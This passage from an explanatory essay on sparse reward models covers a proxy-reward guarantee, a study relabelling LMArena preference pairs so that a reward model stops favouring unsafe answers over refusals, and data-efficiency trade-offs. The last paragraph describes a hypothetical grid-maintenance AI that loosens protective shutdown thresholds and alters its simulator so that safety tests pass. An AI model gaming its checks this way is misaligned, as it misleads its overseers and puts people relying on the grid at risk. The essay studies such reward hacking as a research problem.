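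The guarantee requires that the robot waste no resources and move slowly compared with the updates, and that the person know which attributes matter most at each point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy with only two attributes at a time can lead to the best possible outcome if the robot also leaves all other attributes unchanged.

This is good theoretical support for sparse rewards that developers keep revising, but not for fitting a sparse reward once and optimizing it indefinitely. Revision requires new comparisons, which partly offsets the reduction in preference data that sparsity allows, and the policy may do harm before anyone notices the problem.

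### Inspecting and repairing a reward

A short list of readable features lets a developer look for bad preferences before training a policy. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena, where a refusal feature present in 16% of pairs was associated with a 31-point drop in win rate after controlling for length. They found that voters overwhelmingly chose a less safe response over a correct refusal of a harmful request in the pairs where this feature was strongest.

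They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model was systematically choosing unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

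Relabelling a small number of examples produced a large improvement, but the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues also didn't train a policy on it, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would become safer. The new labels reflect the researchers' judgment of what the reward should be, not a better estimate of what LMArena's voters wanted.

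The case also doesn't involve recovering an omitted feature, since refusal was common and the reward model had learned to penalize it. The same method would probably miss chainsaw advice that appeared in one pair in a thousand, because an autoencoder with 32 features is unlikely to use one for something so rare.

Even when a feature is common, fixing it may leave a related problem in place. LMArena voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual content, and this preference persisted when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

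Movva and colleagues used sparse features to find bad labels, then trained an ordinary, non-sparse reward model on the corrected data. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of inspecting features without restricting the reward to the ones they inspected.

### What to do with the comparisons saved

With 92 relevant features, sparsity reduces the preference data needed by a factor of about seven, but only for reaching a given average error on pairs like those in the dataset. It therefore helps most with features that often differ between the two responses. Whether this reduction is worthwhile depends on how far training will move the policy and how much harm an omitted feature could do. A developer choosing among a few responses from the starting model may need only the main features. Omitted features are more likely to matter after long policy training.

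A dense fit offers only a little protection. Among 10,000 random comparisons, about ten would differ in the chainsaw feature. A fit with a penalty on squared weights could give the feature a rough negative weight from those ten comparisons, while the L1 penalty in the earlier example would need more than 100. But the dense fit would also keep roughly 2,000 other weights, many of them mostly noise, and a policy can exploit those too. With 800 comparisons, neither method would have enough evidence about the chainsaw.

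A developer could instead use some of the saved comparisons to target rare features. Writing 20 pairs for each of 50 known dangers takes 1,000 comparisons, whereas random sampling would need about 20,000 to produce 20 relevant pairs for each feature that appears in one in a thousand pairs. The developer could then exempt those features from the L1 penalty.

This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It also changes the simulator to make the tests pass. A developer could add a penalty for either action after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.
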